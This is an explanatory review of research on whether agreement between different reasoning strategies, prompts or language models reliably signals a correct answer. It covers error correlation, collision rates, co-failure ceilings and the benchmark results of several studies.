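MathPrompter (Imani, Du and Shrivastava, 2023) was an early system that compared the results of different methods. It replaced the numbers in a word problem with letters, then asked a model for an algebraic expression and, separately, for a Python function. It evaluated both on several sets of random values. If the outputs matched every time, it put the original numbers back and computed the answer. It repeated the procedure several times and returned the most frequent result. On MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, it reached 92.5%, compared with 78.7% for step-by-step prompting. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking for agreement, because MathPrompter also made more attempts and used a computer for the arithmetic.

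In the egg problem, suppose each box holds A eggs, each tray holds B, and C containers hold D eggs in total. The number of eggs in trays is then B(D − AC)/(B − A), which gives 30 for the original numbers. An expression and a function with unrelated errors will almost never match when tested at several random sets of values. But a model that counts trays instead of eggs will write (D − AC)/(B − A) both times, and the two versions will match at any values.

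*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a similar comparison to save money. GPT-3.5-turbo answered each question several times in text and several times by writing a program. If the most common text answer matched the most common program answer, the system accepted it. Otherwise, it passed the question to GPT-4, which cost 30 times as much per output token. The table gives averages over six test sets covering mathematics, dates, navigation, and cause and effect.

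| Answers compared | Final accuracy | Cost relative to GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two text prompts with different worked examples | 90.5% | 31% |
| Two program prompts with different worked examples | 89.4% | 32% |
| One text prompt and one program prompt | 92.5% | 40% |
| None (GPT-4 answers every question) | 93.1% | 100% |

Text and programs disagreed more often, so the mixed system sent more questions to GPT-4, which accounted for some of its accuracy. At an equal cost of about 35%, a version that set a threshold on the agreement rate reached 92.4% with mixed methods and 91.2% with two text prompts, so mixing itself gave a modest advantage.

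The results also put bounds on how often the two methods agreed on a wrong answer. On GSM8K, the mixed system was wrong on 5.3% of questions. Those errors were either wrong answers it had accepted or GPT-4's errors on the remaining questions. GPT-4 alone was wrong on 4.2% of the whole set, so its errors can account for at most 4.2 of the 5.3 percentage points. Text and code must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for roughly 1% to 5% of all questions. The same calculation gives 3% to 7% for two text prompts.

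When GPT-3.5-turbo made a mistake while reasoning in text, a second text prompt often gave the same wrong answer, while a program more often gave a different one. Yue and colleagues found that when the program's answer differed, it was right in 43% of cases and wrong in a new way in 57%. In that 57%, the program didn't correct the mistake, but its disagreement was still a useful warning. The collision rate captures this benefit, but the error correlation does not.

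### The steps that strategies share

In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, two brothers sell lemonade. Each gallon takes 3 dollars of lemons and 2 dollars of sugar, and yields 20 glasses that sell for 50 cents each. The brothers make a profit of 25 dollars, and the task is to find how much they spent on lemons. A gallon brings in 10 dollars and costs 5, for a profit of 5, so they sold five gallons and spent 15 dollars on lemons.

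Under both text prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the 10 dollars of revenue as profit and calculated that the brothers had sold only two and a half gallons. The program prompt happened to produce the correct reading. If it hadn't, the two strategies would have gone as follows.

| Step | Algebra | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Read the problem | Each gallon makes a profit of 10 | Each gallon makes a profit of 10 |
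| Set it up | 10g = 25 | `gallons = 25 / 10` |
| Calculate | The model works out g = 2.5 | The computer works out 2.5 |
| Find the cost of lemons | 3 × 2.5 = 7.50 | `3 * gallons`, which is 7.5 |

Everything after the first row is correct, and the answers match. Putting 7.50 back into the problem wouldn't expose the mistake either if the model interpreted the problem the same way, because two and a half gallons do bring in 25 dollars.

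Suppose a model solves 100 problems twice, once with written algebra and once by writing code. Both strategies succeed on 84 problems. On ten others, the model's written arithmetic always gives the same wrong number, while its programs are right. It misreads the remaining six and gives the same wrong answer with either strategy. Two algebra paths would agree on all 100 answers, of which 84% are right. Algebra and code would agree on 90 answers, of which 84, or 93%, are right. Comparing algebra with code reveals all ten arithmetic errors but none of the six misreadings, and adding more paths of either kind doesn't change that.

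A tester can check whether a model's error lies in its reasoning or its arithmetic by keeping the reasoning and redoing only the arithmetic. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, in which GPT-4o is instructed to translate a written solution into Python and preserve the logic even where it is flawed. If the program gives the right answer, the original error was in the arithmetic. If the answer is still wrong, the reasoning is probably at fault, and a new program written from scratch by the same model may well repeat the mistake. The translation can't serve as a second line of reasoning because it copies everything except the arithmetic from the first.

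Strategies can also reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes. In the egg problem, one student might get 36 by answering for the boxes instead of the trays, while another might get it by finding the 30 eggs in trays and needlessly subtracting them from 66. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a method for generating such mistakes, which gives a model a problem and a wrong answer and tells it to reason like a confident seventh-grade student who makes one plausible mistake. Repeated sampling can produce several distinct explanations for the same wrong answer.

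### Better votes and more reliable agreement

Mixing strategies could make the majority answer right more often or make an agreed answer more trustworthy, and either can happen without the other. Suppose two algebra paths and one program vote on each problem in the set of 100. The algebra paths outvote the program on the ten arithmetic errors, so the vote is right 84% of the time, the same as with three algebra paths. Unanimous answers, however, are right 93% of the time, compared with 84% for three algebra paths. A developer who measured only the vote's accuracy would miss this improvement.

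In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) studied how trustworthy agreement is within each method separately. They sampled ten paths per question, grouped the answers by agreement rate, and measured the average gap between a group's agreement rate and its accuracy. A gap of zero would mean that answers with 60% agreement are right 60% of the time. Programs had a smaller gap than text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test set, including all ten for OpenAI's models but only five of ten for Llama 2 models.

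Programs were also more accurate, which could by itself narrow the gap. On a test of counting objects, the gap for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 fell from 0.29 to 0.02 while its accuracy rose from 59% to 98%. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, programs still reduced the gap by about 0.10 for the OpenAI models but had no detectable effect for Llama. Whichever method produced the more similar-looking paths usually had the smaller gap, so variety among paths is not a sign that their agreement rate is reliable.

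Neither result measures how reliable an answer is when a program and a chain of text both reach it. The cascade experiments come closer to measuring this, but their reported accuracy also depends on how well GPT-4 answers the remaining questions.

### Eight templates in place of one

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* has the broadest measurement of error correlation under different prompts. The researchers compared eight samples from one prompt with eight samples that each used a different template. For mathematics, the templates included using algebra, estimating first, splitting the problem into parts and working backwards. They tested five models on each of 12 benchmarks.

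The correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, and the average change across all 60 was a 16% drop. Sampling error could not account for the fall in 37 combinations or the rise in one. In the other 22, the direction of the change was uncertain. The one clear rise came from the smallest model on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. The model was guessing, and the templates pushed its guesses towards the same letter. It answered B 77% of the time, although B was correct only half the time.

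A fall of 16% adds little to the effective number of paths. The average correlation with a single prompt was about 0.56, and reducing it by 16% gives 0.47. For eight paths,

effective number before = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.56) = 1.6

effective number after = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.47) = 1.9

The average gain across the 60 combinations was 0.29. Even an unlimited number of paths would count as only 2.1 independent ones, up from 1.8. Voting accuracy changed by less than two points on average in each of the six subject areas and fell slightly in five of them.

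A lower correlation doesn't always mean that the paths catch more of each other's mistakes. If q is the chance that one path is wrong and ρ is the error correlation, then

P(both wrong) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

so joint failures can stay as common as before if ρ falls while q rises. The table applies this formula to the published accuracies and correlations of two models. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The last column is approximate, because the formula treats all eight templates as equally accurate.

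| Test and model | Accuracy of one path | Error correlation | Two paths both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 79% → 71% | 0.59 → 0.31 | 14% → 15% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 69% | 0.52 → 0.36 | 16% → 17% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 67% → 70% | 0.86 → 0.60 | 30% → 22% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 51% → 51% | 0.59 → 0.37 | 39% → 34% |

GSM8K had the largest average fall in correlation of the 12 benchmarks. But the templates also made single paths less accurate for all five models, and by this estimate joint failures didn't become rarer for any of them. On HotpotQA, joint failures became rarer for four of the five models. One possible reason is that the HotpotQA templates change the step where the errors arise. "Identify key facts, then answer" changes how the model reads the passages, whereas "Use algebraic equations" mostly affects what the model does after reading the problem.

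Noise alone can lower the correlation without removing any of the original mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose a method is always right on 80% of problems and always gives the same wrong answer on the other 20%. Its paths have an error correlation of 1. Now suppose that worse prompts make each path fail at random on a tenth of the problems it used to solve, with scattered wrong answers. The correlation drops to 0.64, and the effective number of independent paths among eight rises from 1 to 1.5. Two paths now agree on a right answer for 65% of problems instead of 80%, and still agree on a wrong one for 20%, so an agreed answer is right 76% of the time instead of 80%.

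The experiment shows that templates change the correlation, but not that agreement across templates is more trustworthy. Testing that would have required recording which wrong answers matched, but the researchers scored each path only as right or wrong. Some templates, such as "Show key steps only", also change the style of a solution more than its method. The five models are fairly small and date from before models routinely reasoned at length.

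### Fifty olympiad problems

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach tried mixed strategies on much harder problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each of 50 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. The ordinary prompt asked for exploration, planning and checking. Each of three other prompts gave a different strategy: starting with small cases, working backwards from the constraints, or classifying the problem and applying a standard technique.

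| Attempts with the ordinary prompt | Attempts with the other three prompts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. The 21 ordinary runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so all three mixtures scored well within normal variation. With only one run per mixture, a score would have to differ from 39.3 by about 3.6 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. One prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, 38 and 34 in three runs, which shows how much a single score can mislead. The experiment can't rule out a gain or a loss of two or three problems.

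The paper also reports that the correlation between attempts was already below zero, which would leave nothing for new prompts to remove. For each problem with N attempts, v of them correct, it sets p = v/N and estimates the correlation as

estimate = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The first term in the brackets equals p(v − 1)/(N − 1), so the two lines of algebra are

v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p² = p[(v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N] = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1)

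estimate = −1/(N − 1)

The votes cancel out of the formula, so its result depends only on the number of attempts. Eight attempts give −0.143 and sixteen give −0.067, whether one attempt was correct or all but one were. All 19 published values follow this rule. This happens because the formula takes the average accuracy p from the same few votes whose correlation it is supposed to measure. It also can't be calculated when every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, so it excludes the problems on which the attempts all succeed or fail together.

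These data therefore don't support the near-zero correlation mentioned at the start, or the explanation that sampling had already separated the errors. A valid estimate would pool all the problems, including the unanimous ones, and compare the rate at which two attempts both fail with the average failure rate across all of them.

The study suggests that a competitor with this model and five hours of computing time should not expect a large improvement from mixing these prompts. It didn't test whether answers that several strategies share are more reliable than answers that repeated attempts share. The ordinary prompt also already let the model write and run Python, so the eight "identical" attempts may have used different methods.

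### How many strategies a model can find

Comparing a model's strategies on a problem requires the model to have more than one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human solutions to 80 American competition problems and sorted them into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They counted two solutions as different only if they relied on different decisive steps, not if they just arranged the algebra differently.

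In one of the problems, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds a tower of eight, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One strategy counts the arrangements of all nine cubes, since each tower of eight determines which cube is left over: 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another strategy adds up the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube: 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Comparing the two totals would reveal a slip in one of the three cases. But a solver who treated cubes of the same colour as distinguishable would get the same wrong answer, 9! = 362,880, with both strategies.

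Four leading models of early 2026 solved between 95% and 100% of the problems when asked for a single solution, but they recovered much less of the human list when asked for as many distinct strategies as possible.

| Model | Distinct valid strategies per problem | Share of the human strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.9 | 59% |
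| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | 46% |

Together, the four models found 81% of the human strategies and 50 valid ones that were not on the list. Asking again helped less each time. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 human strategies, the best model had found 39 after three rounds. Models can run out of different methods quickly, and at 1.4 strategies per problem, there is often no second one to compare.

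Asking for several strategies did not reliably raise accuracy either, even though Yang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any strategy reached the right answer. GPT-5.4 solved one more problem than before, Gemini solved the same number, DeepSeek solved two fewer and Claude solved seven fewer. Only Claude's change was larger than chance would readily explain.

These results show how many strategies the models can produce, but not whether the strategies' errors are independent. The models gave so few wrong answers that there was little data on whether errors were correlated. They also wrote all their strategies in one response, so later solutions could draw on earlier answers. A developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should request each strategy in a separate conversation.

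### Prompts that look for different errors

Mixed prompts did much better in a study of proof checking. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct. Other models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Smaller models often accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it, and sometimes they filled in a missing justification without noticing that the proof lacked one.

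The researchers had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would expose such errors. One prompt tells the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs repairs. The model's habit of filling gaps then helps it check the proof, because it has to report each gap it fills. Another prompt has the model look for conclusions that don't follow from their premises, and a third has it look for counterexamples to each stated lemma. With all twelve prompts, gpt-oss-120b correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt.

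The prompts evidently miss different errors, but variety helps less than it appears to from those numbers. The agent had tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and twelve attempts with one prompt would also find more errors than a single attempt. Counting any objection as a success also favours strict prompts, and some of the prompts rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

A second search produced a balanced checker that makes twelve calls. It runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls do. Naik and colleagues compared it with the best single prompt run twelve times, using whichever voting threshold worked best for that prompt. For both models tested, the balanced checker was more accurate and more consistent from one run to the next. A single call with all the instructions merged into one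 long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

This is the fairest comparison of the group because both versions make twelve calls to the same model. On one set of proofs, the mixed checker raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% with its best ordinary prompt to 85.2%. These figures give equal weight to correct and flawed proofs. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three runs rose from 77% to 92%.

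The gain in consistency has a simple mathematical explanation. If call i accepts a given proof with probability pᵢ, and the n calls are independent, the number of acceptances varies between runs with

variance = n × [p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of the pᵢ]

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. Suppose one prompt accepts a certain proof two times in three. Twelve calls then produce eight acceptances on average, right at the threshold, and the proof passes in about 63% of runs. If instead eight calls always accept it and four always reject it, the average is the same but the proof passes every time. The evidence that the steadier verdicts are also more often right is the separate rise in accuracy.

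Even this experiment measured the vote's verdicts, not how often a proof was sound when all twelve calls accepted it. The prompts also partly reflect the labelled proofs on which the agent tuned them, although the improvement carried over to other models and to two further sets of proofs. Unlike most of the mathematics templates, these prompts started from the mistakes the model was making, and the researchers looked for instructions that would change those particular steps.

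## Is agreement between different models better evidence?

Models from different companies repeat one another's mistakes less often than a single model repeats its own, so agreement between them is usually better evidence than agreement among one model's answers. The advantage was large on one set of competition mathematics problems, but it is smaller on multiple-choice questions, where models from different companies often pick the same wrong option.

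### A jury of different models

Liu tested what different models add by keeping the candidate answers fixed and changing only how one was chosen. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem. The first method applied self-consistency to those twelve. In the second, which Liu calls a jury, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem without seeing Qwen's solutions, and a program returned the Qwen answer with the most support among the three.

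| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Jury | A right answer was among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

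On AIME 2024, self-consistency chose the correct answer on 11 problems. The jury did so on 17, which was every problem where a correct answer was among the candidates. On GPQA, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Asking Qwen to grade its own solutions from 0 to 10 did worse than self-consistency on five of the seven tests.

Some of the gain came from the jurors' strength, not their differences. When all four models voted directly on AIME 2024, they were right 70% of the time. Leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered that to 50%, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. To control for strength, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples from each of the same four models, so that average voter accuracy was equal on both sides. Different models were still 12.5 to 16.7 points ahead on the thirty problems of AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and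 GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), three votes from different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of examination questions with up to ten options. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the samples. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

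Liu also used agreement to choose training data. A small Qwen model was trained on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, but only those whose answers matched a majority. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the majority came from its own samples, 4.5 points when it came from three other small models, and 5.5 points when the answer key was used instead. With a larger Qwen model, the other models' majority no longer had an advantage. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points with the model's own majority, 8.5 with the other models' and 10.5 with the answer key. Each figure comes from a single training run.

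### Predicting a panel's false agreement

Liu's formula predicts how a panel will behave from three quantities: the average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a model which errs gives one particular wrong answer, the same one for all the models. Any other wrong answer is assumed to be unique. Each problem has its own probability of a correct answer, which follows a beta distribution with mean a and a spread that produces the correlation ρ. If k = 1/ρ − 1, then for M models

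P(all wrong) = product of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1

P(all agree on one wrong answer) = s^M × P(all wrong)

If four models each have an accuracy of 0.6 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that k = 1, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 19%, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. When s is 0.5, they agree on the wrong answer 1.2% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 97% of the time. When s is 0.9, at the same accuracy and correlation, they agree on the wrong answer 12.5% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right only 75% of the time.

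To predict the accuracy of the vote, the formula adds up the cases in which at least one model is right and the shared wrong answer has no more votes than the right one. Across the seven tests, its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the panel reached 43%, possibly because the formula counts every tie as a correct answer, even when four models give four different answers, as they often do on hard problems.

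The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu measured the three inputs on the same problems, using the answer key. The version with one shared wrong answer also predicted false agreement on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, when the true figure was 14%. Liu fixed this by allowing several popular wrong answers, each with its own measured share. In a stricter and more persuasive check, Liu took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six tests, and the predictions of voting accuracy were no worse.

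The next table shows what happened when the four models answered directly and all agreed.

| Test | All four agree | Agreed answer is wrong | False agreement, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13% | 23% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 30% | 14.3% |

The 3% for GPQA looks reassuring only because the models seldom agreed. They were unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions and wrong on six of those. The zero for AIME comes from 60 problems, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. False agreement also occurs in mathematics, as the OlympiadBench results show.

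Marking errors may have inflated some of these figures, because a program that rejects a right answer given by all four models counts it as agreement on a wrong one. The panel scored 46% on MMLU-Pro, whereas Chen measured 85% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a smaller sample. Liu inspected the six GPQA cases and found that two were right answers in a different form. In a third, the models had given an energy per mole where the key gave the same energy per gram. Others were plainly shared mistakes, including a problem about a particle accelerator in which all four models made the same modelling assumption and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

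On AIME 2024, a panel of four different models voted more accurately than samples of one model, but its level of agreement was a worse guide to whether the vote was right, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. The panel was right on all 15 problems where at least three models agreed, and also on six of the other 15. Those six may explain the lower AUROC, because right answers that win on a split vote raise accuracy but lower AUROC.

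*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison, in which a second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own. On questions of knowledge and arithmetic, signals from this reading detected errors better than first-model signals that required similar compute. Comparing answers written by both models worked better still, as did semantic entropy, which resamples a single model, but both methods required ten to a hundred times as much compute.

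### Different models, same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options, and pairs of models matched on 60% of their shared errors. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. In the other, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, and pairs matched on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% for random choice.

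Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and whether one is wrong is independent of whether the other is. If they pick the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong (a collision rate of 1/3), an answer they agree on is wrong 6% of the time. That rises to 10% at a collision rate of 0.6.

Wrong answers from a single model may still match more often than wrong answers from different models. Althoubi found that two wrong samples from Qwen3-32B matched 59% of the time on MMLU-Pro without reasoning and 77% with it, compared with the 42% between different models. The comparison is rough, because most of the models in the public collection were weaker than Qwen3-32B, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models match more often. In their regression on the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different companies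 matched on 60% of shared errors. The fitted figure rises to 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

Different model names are therefore weak evidence of different errors. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen.

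When nearly all models choose an option that the answer key marks wrong, that option is sometimes correct. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared the errors of 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that all 666 pairs made the same errors more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer key was faulty or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, and most shared errors are real. Models can also all miss a question without agreeing on an answer. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, the share choosing the most popular wrong option ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%.

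Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The table shows, for each pair of models, the number of questions on which both models' majority answers were wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

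The expected numbers come from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. Shuffling preserves each model's general preference for any letter, so a shared reluctance to choose D cannot explain the excess. The excess is clear for Haiku and Sonnet but could be due to chance for Opus. The three rows are not independent tests, since all three use the same GPT-4.1 answers.

GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions. Between 21% and 45% of those shared answers must therefore have been wrong. GPT-4.1's own high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time in Ding's main experiment. Agreement with a second company's model seems to help, but the error rate is still high on questions this difficult. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since on one question all four models chose D and the key listed B.

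### Nine judges and a disputed answer key

Unanimity among Kohli's nine models was useful evidence that an answer was right, though the models counted as only 2.18 independent votes, so it was far weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while a single model was right 67.5% of the time on average. The agreement of the other eight models thus multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about five. On pairs where at least one model dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

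The majority vote was less useful. Kohli repeated the experiment on two other sets of sentences, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where a model chooses the better of two responses.

| Test | Effective number of votes | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

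A developer without the answer key could not be sure of choosing the best model. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy gained at most 0.2 points. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy to 69.2% on the main test.

The answer key is open to dispute. For the sentence pairs, it is the most common choice among 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included as many pairs with high human disagreement as with low. Suppose 45 annotators say that one sentence is neutral towards another, 40 say that it contradicts it, and 15 say that it follows from it. The key is then "neutral", and nine models that answer "contradiction" count as unanimously wrong, although 40 annotators chose the same answer. This may have happened often. When all nine models were wrong on the main test, about half of their errors were answering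 "contradiction" where the key had a different label. The models may interpret the word more strictly than most annotators do.

Ambiguity cannot fully explain the low effective number. It was still only 2.67 on the 179 of the 1,000 main pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

### Why pairs of models can't reveal joint failure

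Error correlations and collision rates are measured on two models at a time. Chen points out that they cannot determine the co-failure rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong. For example, three models, A, B and C, might each attempt two sets of four problems.

| Problem | Models that are wrong, first set | Models that are wrong, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
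| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both sets, each model is wrong on half of the problems and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. The error correlation between every pair is therefore zero, and the effective number of votes is three. But the three models never all fail together in the first set, while in the second they do so on a quarter of the problems. If each problem has two possible answers, a unanimous answer is always right in the first set and always wrong in the second, whereas the majority vote is right on 25% of problems in the first set and 75% in the second.

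A system that returns one of its models' answers, whether it takes a vote or picks a model for each question, is wrong whenever all its models are, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. The accuracy ceiling was therefore 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%.

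A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%. The fitted prediction matched the data for two models, but fell further below the observed rate as Chen added more. A small group of problems that every model fails would produce this pattern, as in the earlier example with traps. Because there were only 17 such problems, the size of the shortfall is uncertain, and the observed rate could be 1.7 to 3.4 times the 2.1% prediction.

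The 5.2% is probably too high. In Liu's experiment, at least one of Qwen's twelve solutions was right on 98.6% of the 500 problems in the same test, leaving seven unsolved. But Chen counted 17 problems in a subset of those 500 that 67 models, including Qwen3-235B, all failed. Strict marking or responses that stopped too early could make every model appear to fail on the same problem.

### The same questions without options

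Chen found no co-failures when 52 models answered 130 GPQA questions in the usual multiple-choice form, meaning that each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then gave the questions to 18 models in free-response form. All 18 got the same ten wrong out of the 79 questions for which every model produced an answer that could be marked, a co-failure rate of 12.7%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% for the eleven models that took both versions.

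Lucky guesses explain much of the contrast. If none of 18 models knows the answer to a four-option question and each guesses independently, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.75^18, or 0.6%, so at least one will nearly always be right by chance. Free-response questions remove this luck, so the free-response figure is a better measure of what the models know.

The co-failure rate also depends on the marking. Five language models judged whether each answer matched the key, and the majority decided. The rate would have been 24.1% if Chen had required all five to accept an answer, and 3.8% if one acceptance had been enough. Some questions may also become unclear without their options. In the energy problem from Liu's experiment, for example, a model that can't see the options can't know that the key is in units per gram.

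Chen did not count how often the wrong answers matched, so false agreement could be much rarer than co-failure. Providing answer options makes it less likely that every model is wrong, but more likely that any two wrong models give the same answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. All 15 models failed on only 1.6% of the questions (the co-failure rate), but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

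### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions are and how many answers are possible. The table uses the formula for two agreeing models to give the probability that an agreed answer is wrong. It assumes that the models' errors are independent apart from the matching of wrong answers.

| Accuracy of each model | Wrong answers match 50% of the time | Wrong answers match 5% of the time |
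|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 53% | 10% |

If two models give the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong, their agreement is excellent evidence on easy questions but almost worthless on hard ones. When wrong answers are more scattered, agreement is much stronger evidence on hard questions, which helps to explain why Liu's panel did so well when it agreed on AIME problems. Correlated errors would raise the figures for wrong agreement, as would a few questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

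The studies also use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared the rate of matching with the rate expected from random choice among the wrong options. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two collections with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct response depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The language models looked strongly correlated when they assumed that all items were equally difficult, but when they let difficulty vary, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

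Adjusting for difficulty does not make the agreed answers any more reliable. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so "difficulty" includes how tempting a particular wrong option is. If nearly every model chooses wrong option C, the analysis treats that as a property of option C, which leaves little agreement to be explained by similarity between the models. A user who trusts the agreement still gets the wrong answer. The baseline with varying difficulty helps to show whether the models resemble one another in some further way, but a user deciding whether to believe them needs to know how often they agree on a wrong answer, whatever the cause.

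The result also depends on which models are in the analysis. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, because any question they all missed looked hard. As they added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that any pattern of joint successes and failures can be described as independent if the analysis allows enough hidden features of the questions. Difficulty explained much less in Kohli's test, probably because Kohli measured it by human disagreement. Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' own answers, so mistakes the models share can be counted as difficulty.

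A third baseline is the best single model, which panels often fail to beat because weaker models can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 possible three-model panels drawn from 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote on MMLU-Pro scored an average of 10 points below the panel's best model. In the test on Colombian law, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5% of the time.

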